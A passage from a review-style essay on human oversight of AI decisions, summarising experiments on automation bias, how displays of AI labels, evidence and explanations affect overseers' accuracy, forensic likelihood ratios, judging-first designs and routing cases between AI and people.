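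Other results fit less well. In the experiment by Vinas and colleagues, neither physicians' attitudes to AI nor their views of this system's reliability predicted how they treated patients. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people who believed computers were superior were only slightly more likely to make commission errors. Such beliefs had strongly predicted these errors in their earlier work, where the contrary data were easy to see. They suggest that effort matters more when the evidence takes work to find. If so, authority may mostly explain the strong form, and saving effort the weak one.

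People may also protect themselves by following a label they don't believe in, and better evidence would not change their decision. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools were reliable but preferred to use them because the tools made their decisions less risky for themselves.

Finally, overseers may doubt their own skill. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best, and pathologists with more experience relied on the AI less. In the ear study, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of disagreements, and junior residents did so in about 80%. But Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that experienced pilots were more likely to make errors of omission, and the breast-screening readers had many years of practice. Experience may protect people more against wrong labels than against missing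 ones.

If this last explanation is right, some deference may not be a bias. When a pathologist is unsure and the AI has usually been right, following it is sensible. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that what matters is whether trust matches the system's real abilities, however confident the person is. They imagine a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant creditworthy, then defers to an AI's "high risk" label despite knowing that its training data included too few people with irregular incomes like the applicant's.

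The loan officer is clearly wrong to defer because he knows a specific reason to distrust this label, whereas the pathologists had no such reason on record. Jovchevski and colleagues would judge the pathologists' trust by whether their decisions turned out right, but a sensible decision can turn out badly.

### Category or score

"Abnormal" sounds more final than "62%", but these studies don't show whether overseers set contrary evidence aside because they saw a category instead of a score. Dratsch and colleagues, Kahn and colleagues, and Vinas and colleagues all used categories, and none had a group that saw a score for the same cases. Rosbach and colleagues used only a percentage. Comparing the radiologists with the pathologists wouldn't help, because the tasks and the systems' error rates also differed.

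Some participants in Bartlett and McCarley's dot experiment saw scores, but these made no clear difference, perhaps because nobody had explained them. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias is stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis. This suggests that the form of the output matters, but the finding may not apply to a label such as "abnormal", which doesn't recommend an action.

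A proper test would use the same recordings and the same AI for every doctor, but show some doctors only the label "abnormal", others only a score such as "62%", and the rest both. Recordings just above the threshold would be most useful, because that is where the label leaves out the most uncertainty. If the label itself causes over-reliance, doctors who see only "abnormal" should accept more of the AI's errors on these recordings than doctors who see the score, and the difference should be smaller for recordings that score 95%.

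### Wrong advice from people

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong advice from people misleads in the same way. The trial by Qazi and colleagues can't show whether this is true, because no group received the same errors from a human colleague.

Other experiments mostly support the objection. *Do as AI say* (Gaube and colleagues, 2021), as described by Sánchez, gave physicians identical wrong advice attributed to either an AI or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. In the aircraft experiment, the public switched in 12.1% of trials with AI advice and 11.1% with a human analyst's advice, while cadets switched in 6.5% and 6.1%. Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern among lay people in an earlier study that did not attribute the labels to an AI. The main exception is the cooperation game by Klingbeil and colleagues, which asked people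 to predict a stranger's behaviour, a very different task from reading a mammogram.

So "automation bias" may often be a misleading name for a general tendency to trust advice too much. If so, warning doctors about the failings of computers would help little, since they could heed the warnings and still accept any confident second opinion. A wrong label would be just as harmful, though, and a flaw in a widely used system can produce the same mistake in many hospitals, whereas a mistaken colleague affects only the cases they discuss.

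### Why other studies find the opposite

The same person can give AI too much weight in some cases and too little in others, so the evidence of under-reliance doesn't contradict the evidence of over-reliance. Suppose an overseer and an AI disagree in 100 cases, and the AI is right in 80 of them. An overseer who follows the AI in half of these cases, chosen at random, will be right in 50. A researcher who studied only the AI's 20 wrong labels would find that the overseer followed 10 of them and report over-reliance. Another who compared the overseer's 50 right answers with the 80 they would have got by always following the AI would report under-reliance.

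Like the first study, experiments on automation bias tend to include many wrong labels and mainly measure how often people accept them. Agarwal and colleagues instead compared radiologists with an ideal reader across all kinds of predictions, so they could also detect too little trust in the AI. Their radiologists had to read each X-ray anyway, so ignoring the AI took no extra work.

The mammography experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones. If right suggestions help, this makes the effect of bad advice look larger than a comparison with unaided readers would. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy even compared with having no AI advice.

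Measures of under-reliance can also be misleading. Kahn and colleagues report "algorithm aversion", the rejection of correct advice, in about 45% of the easier AI trials for both cadets and the public. Since about half of all the advice was correct, this would mean that people rejected roughly 90% of the correct advice. The 45% probably includes many trials in which the advice matched a person's correct first answer, so they had nothing to change.

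The ear study shows that when an AI is accurate, clinicians can be wrong far more often after rejecting its diagnosis than after accepting it. Clinicians and the AI disagreed in 499 of 1,300 assessments. The clinicians' final answer was wrong in 16 of the 395 cases where they accepted the AI's diagnosis and in 71 of the 104 where they rejected it.

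## Choosing what overseers see

In most of the experiments on automation bias, everyone who got advice saw it in the same form, but a designer can change that form. Suppose an AI has checked the sentence "Strawberries are a good source of vitamin C" and concluded that it is accurate. The overseer's screen could show only the evidence the AI found, such as a line from a nutrition table. It could show only the label "accurate", or the label with a confidence figure or the AI's reasoning. It could also show one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", and leave the overseer to choose.

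### An experiment with ten displays

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested all of these options at Google DeepMind. The study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini (then called Bard) gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and their majority view counted as the correct answer.

The AI, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and labelled the sentence "accurate" or "inaccurate". It did this 50 times per sentence. Its verdict was the most common label, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that label. This confidence was fairly well calibrated.

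The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individual online workers, who could search the web but had no AI help, were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority vote of the five or so people who rated each sentence raised this to 80.6%.

But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the workers' majority vote. When people decided these sentences and the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

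Jain and colleagues then looked for a display that would help people with the 280 hard sentences. They tested ten groups of about 70 workers. One group had no AI help, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw two full outputs arguing for opposite labels. The table gives individual accuracy for the group without help and for eight of the nine displays. "Better" and "worse" mean a statistically significant difference from having no help.

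| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Quotations and reasoning, no label | Better | No clear change |
| Label only | Better | No clear change |
| Label and confidence | Better | Worse |
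| Quotations, reasoning and label | 86% (better) | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, label and confidence | 84% (better) | Worse |
| Two opposed arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

Across all 280 sentences, people shown search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for those without help. No other display significantly improved accuracy.

The fuller displays helped most when the AI was right, but they did enough harm when it was wrong to roughly cancel out the benefit. People who saw the quotations, reasoning and label were right 69.8% of the time overall. This implies that they were right in only about 45% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 61.5% for people without help. Every display carried warnings that the AI could be mistaken. In a further test, participants could earn a bonus of an hour's pay for 80% accuracy, but the full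 display still did as much harm.

If these effects carried over to other sentences, people would do better with the full display than with the quotations when the AI was right more than about three-quarters of the time. But an organisation would have little reason to use the full display with such an AI. If the AI was right 95% of the time, people using the full display would be right about 84% of the time, so it would be better to let the AI decide.

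### How firm the result is

The case for showing only evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. If a display had no effect, a difference as large as the one for quotations would still arise by chance about 2% of the time. If none of the nine displays had an effect, the chance of at least one difference that large would be up to about 20%. Quotations also did significantly better than just two of the other displays, the opposed arguments and the label with confidence.

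It's also too early to call a bare label safe. People who saw one did somewhat worse when the AI was wrong, but the drop was not statistically significant. The estimated harm from the label with confidence was only slightly above the largest estimate among the displays the table lists as "no clear change", so the experiment doesn't establish that adding a confidence figure makes a harmless label harmful.

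Jain and colleagues also note that they sorted sentences by whether the AI's final label was right, but an AI can find sound evidence and then draw the wrong conclusion from it. In those cases, people may have done well with the quotations because the quotations were correct.

To test the quotations together with routing, the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations. The majority vote was now right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the other 1,638 sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, from 89.3% when the AI was combined with unassisted people. However, the researchers had chosen the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, which tends to exaggerate the benefit of routing.

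Practice may also explain much of the extra two points. The new ratings came from a pool that included everyone who had taken part before, while the 89.3% came from the first round. When Jain and colleagues later ran all the conditions at the same time with practised workers, routing to unassisted people gave 90.3% and routing to people with quotations gave 90.5%, so the quotations no longer helped measurably. The fullest display, with reasoning, label and confidence, now cut individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

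So a display that helps new overseers may be useless to the same people a few months later, and an organisation would have to keep testing it. The AI is also old by now. A better fact-checker would leave fewer sentences where people could add anything, and those sentences might need a different display.

### Explanations make people readier to accept

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had found a similar pattern earlier, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 online workers to judge claims about Wikipedia topics. Other people had written the claims to be misleading. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, gave the right verdict on 78% of them.

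| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People were about equally accurate overall with passages (73%) and with explanations (74%). They took one minute per claim with explanations, compared with two and a half with passages, but when ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw its explanations did worse than chance. Showing the passages alongside the explanation removed the time saving and didn't significantly reduce the errors. With only 16 people in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

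Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, ran a larger comparison. They gave 162 people tables of answers, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could check them against the full article, another against the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third against an AI's explanation.

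Of the answers people judged, 70% were correct. People accepted 71.5% when they saw the full article, 86.5% when they saw the explanation and 64.7% when they saw the retrieved paragraphs. Retrieved paragraphs can therefore make people reject too many answers.

Combining these figures with each group's overall accuracy gives approximate acceptance rates. People shown the full article accepted about 91% of the right answers and 26% of the wrong ones. Those shown paragraphs accepted 84% and 19%, and those shown explanations accepted 98% and 60%. All three groups could tell right answers from wrong ones about equally well (a d′ of 1.8 to 2.0 in signal detection theory), so the displays mainly changed the threshold at which people accepted an answer.

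The best display would then depend on how common errors are and how much harm they do. If only 5% of the answers were wrong and people kept the same habits, those who saw explanations would be right 95% of the time, compared with 90% for those who saw the full article and 84% for those who saw the paragraphs. But people who saw explanations would also let through 60% of the errors, a poor result if the organisation employs them to catch errors.

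The explanations in this study were unusually one-sided. Irons and colleagues told the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would explain whether it thought the answer was correct. Despite its instructions, the AI sometimes explained that the answer was wrong. Explanations from an honest attempt to check the answers would probably have misled fewer people.

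### Evidence one click away

Showing overseers evidence helps only if they look at it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite studies in which only 10–28% of people followed AI systems' links to outside sources. In their own experiment, they put the evidence in the same window as the AI's verdict, one click away. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both evidence documents for every claim they assessed, and only three never opened any.

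All participants saw the AI's verdict on eight claims, with a certainty figure. Some also got an explanation of the verdict, and others got an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain. These explanations made people open less of the evidence. Of the participants who got no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55–57% of those who got one.

However, explanations did not make people rely on wrong verdicts significantly more often. Participants accepted 36% of the AI's wrong verdicts when they saw no explanation, 39% when they saw an explanation of the verdict and 32% when they saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause over-reliance if people can easily access the evidence.

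That may be right, but the experiment had no group without evidence, so we can't tell whether the evidence made the difference. Participants also chose between using the AI's verdict and doing "more research", which took no effort because they never had to do the research. A reviewer with a queue of cases would probably be less willing to choose more research. The researchers added that choice and a five-minute limit because people in early trials mostly read the evidence and ignored the AI.

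### Two opposed arguments

Showing people a case for each side protects them from being misled by one persuasive but wrong argument. In the study by Si and colleagues, it raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong. But it lowered their accuracy from 87% to 73% when the verdict was right, since they no longer knew which side ChatGPT favoured. When the AI is right 78% of the time, hiding its verdict withholds a lot of useful information.

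A fluent AI can also invent facts to support its side. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. In the argument against the claim, the AI correctly ranked him fifth, but in the argument for it, the AI ranked him third and cited Wikipedia. A reader without the source could not tell which ranking was correct.

In a Google DeepMind study, showing people arguments for both sides neither helped nor hurt, and they may have ignored the arguments. That display had twice as much text as the next longest, and the researchers hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides. An AI trained for debate might do better, so this is weak evidence against showing opposing arguments.

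### Who selects the evidence

"Evidence alone" is a slightly misleading name for the DeepMind display, because the AI had chosen the evidence. The researchers ran the AI many times and displayed quotations from a run that had reached the majority verdict. An overseer could often have guessed the label from these quotations. A program checked that every quotation appeared word for word in a search result, which prevents invented quotations but can't detect relevant ones the AI left out.

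Suppose an AI marks a summary "inaccurate" because the summary dates a meeting 14 May, and the AI shows the overseer an email that says 7 May. The email is genuine and the overseer reads it correctly. But if the AI missed a later email moving the meeting to the 14th, the overseer will confidently confirm a false alarm.

Si and colleagues found that for 18.5% of their claims, the ten passages lacked at least one sentence needed to settle the question. ChatGPT, working from the same passages, was right on 68% of those claims, compared with 80% of the others. People were also less accurate on the claims with missing evidence, so the same gap can mislead both the AI and its overseer.

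The selection method can also favour the AI's answer. Irons and colleagues used a search that ranked paragraphs by the words they shared with the answer, which may miss a paragraph that contradicts the answer in different words. Short extracts also suit some questions better than others. People checked simple facts about equally well with the full article, the paragraphs or the explanation. On lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with the explanation, and appeared to do better than those with the paragraphs.

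A designer can reduce these risks by linking each extract to the full source and letting overseers run their own searches. It would also help to run a separate search for evidence against the label, and to list what the system searched and what it left out. The same concern applies in forensic work to the material that police send to a laboratory. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for England and Wales, warns that analysing only part of the material collected could produce a misleading opinion.

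Overseers also need to know where the evidence came from. Warren and colleagues withheld the names of sources so that participants' loyalties would not affect the results. Many participants tried to judge a document's reliability by its style, and some trusted it more because it contained statistics. An AI could fill a page with statistics from a worthless source, so an interface that hides the source encourages people to rely on misleading signs.

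### The note about Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, a US strike hit a school in Minab. The case shows what can happen when evidence never reaches the people who rely on a label. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the US military had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. But the tool wasn't linked to the official database from which the military develops targets, so commanders never saw the note.

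Staff reviewed the building several times over the following years without updating the database. The military used images that were seven years old, according to the New York Times. The screen would have had to show the date of the images and any later note about the same place to give a careful officer reason for doubt.

The military has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, and it is unclear whether anyone used it in this case. Some targeting experts hope for a system that automatically compares this intelligence with public services such as Google Maps and sends mismatches to a person. That could have helped here if the maps showed the school.

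The AI's part in the strike is disputed. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Palantir's Maven system, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but does not say that the school was among them. According to the Los Angeles Times, investigators found that the central failures were the missed note and systems that did not share data. A human planner using the same database would have found the same label, so removing the AI would not have fixed the missing link between systems.

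### Reporting strength instead of a verdict

Overseers with good evidence may still want to know how the AI interpreted it. The AI can give them a category or a confidence figure, or it can give them a likelihood ratio, an alternative that forensic scientists have developed. An examiner who compares a crime-scene fingerprint with a suspect's can report the label "identification", or can give a likelihood ratio by saying that the similarities are, for example, 1,000 times more probable if the suspect left the print than if someone else did.

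*Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* argues that categorical conclusions are logically flawed. "Identification" means that the suspect is certainly the source, but the print alone can't justify that, because the answer also depends on who else could have left it. If the odds before the comparison were 1 to 10,000, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises the probability to only 9%. If they were 1 to 10, the same ratio raises it to 99%. Reporting a likelihood ratio lets the examiner state how strong the similarity is and leaves the rest of the case to the court. The Royal Statistical Society and the American Statistical Association, among others, support this approach.

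The Forensic Science Regulator prefers a calculated number when there is enough good data. When data are limited, experts should give an order of magnitude and a phrase from a fixed scale. On this scale, "slightly more probable" stands for a ratio of about 3 to 10, "more probable" for tens, "much more probable" for hundreds and "very much more probable" for thousands. Experts who have only their experience should use the phrase alone and make clear that they are relying on experience. The Regulator still allows categorical opinions, mainly for ruling out a source or for identifying a material when no plausible alternative exists.

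Small changes in wording can alter the meaning. In an example from the University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty*, fibres provide "50 times more support" for an activity having taken place in the living room than in the bedroom. A reader could easily conclude that the living room is 50 times more likely. This is the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence with that of the explanation. The Regulator therefore asks experts to also tell the court that their opinion does not indicate which account is more likely to be true.

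An AI's label could come with the same kind of statement. For the heart-sound system, the screen might show that the label "abnormal" is about nine times more probable for an abnormal heart than for a healthy one. Doctors in a clinic and in a screening programme could then combine this ratio with their own base rates, which they can't safely do with a confidence figure tuned on other patients. *Evidential strength of categorical expert witness statements* (2024) shows how to calculate such ratios for the categories experts already use, based on tests of the experts' performance. An AI's ratio can be calculated in much the same way from its sensitivity and specificity.

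A system that used words instead of numbers would need similar tests. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* measured likelihood ratios for face comparisons and found them modest compared with the phrases experts use. It suggests that DNA evidence, which can produce very large ratios, influenced the scales those phrases come from.

### Whether people understand the number

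Most people use likelihood ratios badly, even though they may be the correct way to report evidence. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviews 17 papers on how lay people respond to them. In many of the experiments, participants gave the odds of guilt, or of a match, before and after reading the expert's statement. Dividing the later odds by the earlier ones gives the "effective" likelihood ratio, which is the weight participants actually gave the evidence.

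This weight was nearly always far too small. When the stated ratio was 1 million, the median effective ratio was often less than 10. In one experiment, participants gave a ratio of 100 a median weight below 10, whether they read it as a likelihood ratio, as a 1-in-100 chance of a random match or as "moderate" support.

Some caution about such numbers is reasonable. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a laboratory mix-up would produce a false match, the evidence's actual likelihood ratio can't be much more than 1,000, however large the calculated one is, though that is still far more than 10.

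In most experiments, people gave more weight to large ratios than to small ones. Morrison and colleagues suspect that people mainly distinguish numbers below some point between 100 and 450 from numbers above it. *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (2023) describes an experiment in which jurors' estimates did not differ significantly between fingerprint ratios of 10 and 100,000. If overseers respond the same way, they may not notice the difference between AI labels with ratios of 3 and 30, although that difference should often change their decision.

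People can even misread which way evidence points when it is described in words. Some participants took "weak or limited" support for a claim as evidence against it. At the port, an inspector who read that a scan gave "weak support" for contraband might become less suspicious of the container.

Explaining likelihood ratios has not helped much so far. In a 2025 experiment, participants watched videos of expert testimony, and only some heard an explanation of what a likelihood ratio means. The researchers excluded people who began with even odds, because they could have reached the right answer by committing the prosecutor's fallacy. Among the rest, 7 of the 232 who heard the explanation gave the ratio its correct weight, compared with 2 of the 272 who didn't.

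The review *Current state*, on DNA evidence, draws a more hopeful conclusion from an experiment by Bali and Martire, who also worked on the Morrison review. When participants read a whole expert report instead of an extract, presenting the conclusion as a likelihood ratio, a phrase or a category made no significant difference. *Current state* therefore recommends likelihood ratios, since they seem no harder to understand than simple categories. But participants may have understood all the formats equally badly, and other studies have found that the format affects decisions.

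Most of these experiments asked students or members of the public for a few judgments about a criminal case. An overseer who sees the same system's labels every day and learns how the cases turned out might do better. A computer could also do the multiplication, or show a doctor how many of the practice's recent "abnormal" labels were right.

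## Choosing when overseers see the label and which cases they get

In most of the experiments on displays, people saw the AI's output before they had formed their own view. A designer can instead withhold the label until the overseer has recorded a verdict, or let the AI decide some cases without an overseer.

### Recording a verdict first

Cognitive forcing functions are devices that make people think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, and gives checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" as examples. With AI, in one common version, overseers give their own verdict before they see the label.

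A doctor who must classify a heart recording before she sees the AI's label has to listen to the recording, which should prevent the weak form of automation bias. She also can't imagine a murmur because the label reported one. Her practice gets a record of her unaided verdicts, so it can later count how often she and the AI were each right when they disagreed. But each case takes longer, and her verdict comes from the same recording as the label, so if both report a murmur, she can still count the same evidence twice.

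Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an early test with 199 online workers. The workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw them only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

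| Workers who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled people's accuracy on questions the AI got wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on them. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing probably lowered accuracy when the AI was right; the averages imply a drop from about 72% to 67%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, forcing would help only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first is best.

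People often find the most effective forcing designs frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison*. In the meal experiment, workers rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but did not trust or like them significantly less. The designs mostly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking, and those people did like them less.

Later results are mixed. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments from 2024, including one in which 150 people in Spain judged whether defendants were guilty. People who judged before they saw wrong AI advice were more accurate than those who saw it first, and seeing correct advice first did not consistently help. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which none of three forcing methods reduced the bias from AI recommendations.

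Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the two orders in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases from photographs. Participants either judged first and then saw the AI's suggestion, or saw the suggestion first and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the orders in either group, though the estimate for physicians was imprecise.

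Xu and colleagues still recommend judging first. They report that seeing wrong suggestions first led to worse outcomes in both groups and usually produced more "deferential" participants, who were wrong in every case where the AI was wrong. This measure is weak for the physicians because each saw only two or three wrong suggestions, and without AI their first-choice diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. If those cases were as hard as the rest, a physician who ignored the AI would count as deferential about three-quarters of the time.

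The largest increase among physicians was 19 percentage points, when a chatbot-written explanation came first. With 153 physicians spread over eight conditions, that is a difference of three or four people. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead author's department, says that doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first. That may be true, but these figures only weakly support it.

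### The heart-sound experiment

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when a heart-sound AI breaks down, and whether judging a case before seeing the AI's label helps. The AI had a stated sensitivity of 97% and specificity of 89%. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians.

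Each participant classified 40 recordings as "normal" or "abnormal", in four blocks of ten. Half the recordings in each block were abnormal. The instructions said that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had set its labels by hand so that 90% were right in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. (A system with the stated sensitivity and specificity would be 96% accurate only if seven in eight recordings were abnormal. With half abnormal, it would be right 93% of the time.)

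Half the participants saw the label just before they heard the recording. The other half listened, gave a verdict and a confidence rating, saw the label and then gave a final verdict. Everyone could replay the recording at any time, as often as they liked.

Assisted accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The unaided verdicts of those who judged first did not decline significantly, so harder recordings or tiredness can't easily explain the fall. People with the AI did worse than the AI alone in the first block, but in the later blocks they did better than the AI and worse than people judging unaided.

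Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the people who judged first were right 52% of the time and those who saw the label first 65%. The researchers found a significant difference in how the two groups changed across the blocks. But given how much individuals varied, a gap as large as the last block's would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The experiment is stronger evidence that judging first didn't help than that it reduced accuracy.

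Every label in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so anyone who changed their verdict to match the label gave up a correct answer they had reached moments before. This is clearer evidence of deference than the pathology study could provide, because its two answers were given two weeks apart.

Deferring to the label was still reasonable in any single case. If a physician is right 80% of the time whether or not the heart is normal, their reading has a likelihood ratio of 4. By the stated figures, the label "abnormal" should have had a ratio of 8.8, and "normal" should have favoured a healthy heart by about 30 to 1. Someone who believed those figures should usually have followed the label, but it was a mistake to keep believing them.

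Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned declining reliability without a prompt, and 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system. Those who judged first became less confident in their unaided verdicts, although these were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to question their own judgment instead of the AI.

A computer could have detected this by counting disagreements. A physician who is right 80% of the time would disagree with the AI on two or three of the first ten recordings and on about eight of the last ten. So a hospital may have good reason to collect first verdicts even if they don't improve the decisions made at the time. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions, and they add that judging first may help physicians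 keep their diagnostic skills.

The design limits what we can conclude about real failures. The blocks always came in the same order, and the AI went from nearly reliable to always wrong within 40 cases. A real fault might be subtler, or come and go. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction, so they can't separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the wrong labels. The mismatch alone probably did little, because participants' unaided verdicts on the same mismatched material did not get significantly worse. Participants also had no patient to examine and only brief background details, and nearly half had no professional experience.

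### Letting the AI hand cases over

Withholding doubtful labels is another way to protect overseers from them. In selective prediction, the AI gives a label only if it is confident enough, and otherwise abstains. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces the study of the trade-off between errors and abstentions back to Chow (1970). In the simplest version, each error carries a penalty of 1 and each abstention carries a fixed penalty, such as 0.1. With those penalties, the AI should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10%.

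That rule ignores how well the person will do. In learning to defer, as *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) explains, the designer usually models the performance of the human expert who will take over. It works roughly as follows:

1. Collect cases with known answers, along with the AI's prediction and the overseer's unaided verdict on each.
2. Estimate how often each of them is wrong on different kinds of case.
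3. Put a price on the overseer's time, in the same units as the cost of an error.
4. Give each new case to whoever has the lower expected cost.

Suppose the heart-sound AI has a 30% chance of being wrong about a noisy recording, and the doctor has a 35% chance. If we add a penalty of 0.1 for the doctor's time, handing the case over has a total penalty of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the AI, so the AI should keep it. For a faint murmur, the AI might have a 25% chance of error and the doctor 5%. Handing that case over has a penalty of 0.15, compared with 0.25 for the AI, so the doctor should get it. The simpler rule would send her both cases. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) treated the AI's predictions and the routing of cases as one problem, so that developers can train an AI to do best on the cases it will keep.

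Researchers often test these methods by combining unaided human verdicts with AI verdicts in a simulation. This assumes that when the AI abstains, people judge the case as they would without an AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who read the records of patients in acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, COPD (a chronic lung disease), any combination of these or none. The AI scored each condition separately.

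For some clinicians, the researchers replaced the AI's wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you". They also withheld a few correct predictions, as a real system would. The table covers only the conditions they marked for withholding.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
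| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra misses. Clinicians may have taken an abstention on heart failure to mean the patient didn't have it, although they had confirmed beforehand that an abstention was not an opinion. Or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. The drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in misses was. Clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could have contributed.

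Jabbour and colleagues contrast this with an earlier conservation task, where people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, and deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. Hiding all of an AI's output may therefore be safer when its confidence is low for part of a case. Clinicians who had used AI tools at work did recover their full accuracy when the predictions were withheld, but they also tended to be older and were more likely to be physicians, so experience with AI may not be the reason.

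### Measuring what people do with a probability

Testing every combination of ways to show labels and route cases would take too many experiments. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) proposes a shortcut for questions with two answers. In the version revised in August 2026, the shortcut requires only two measurements.

The designer needs to know how often the AI gives each probability, after calibration, and how often people are right when they see that probability, which the paper calls V(x). For example, V(0.7) is people's accuracy on statements that the AI rates as 70% likely to be true. V(x) is a "sufficient statistic", meaning that the designer needs to know nothing else about how people think, because it already includes the effects of any laziness, distrust or overconfidence.

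An AI that gives a probability of x will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If this is higher than V(x), the designer should let the AI decide, and otherwise give the case to a person. The shape of V(x) also determines what to show that person. If its graph curves upwards, people do better with exact probabilities than with averages over several cases. For instance, they would be more accurate seeing 40% on one case and 60% on another than seeing 50% on both.

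To measure V(x), the researchers had 1,501 online participants judge 30 statements each from a Wikipedia-based collection. Participants saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true and could search the web. When that probability was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, so their judgment improved accuracy a lot. When it was 24%, they were right about 73% of the time, less than the 76% they could have reached by always answering "false". The best policy was to let the AI decide whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%.

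The researchers then tested five designs on new participants.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI if confident, otherwise people | AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | Only the share of true statements among their cases | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People | AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People | One of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
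| People | Only the overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |

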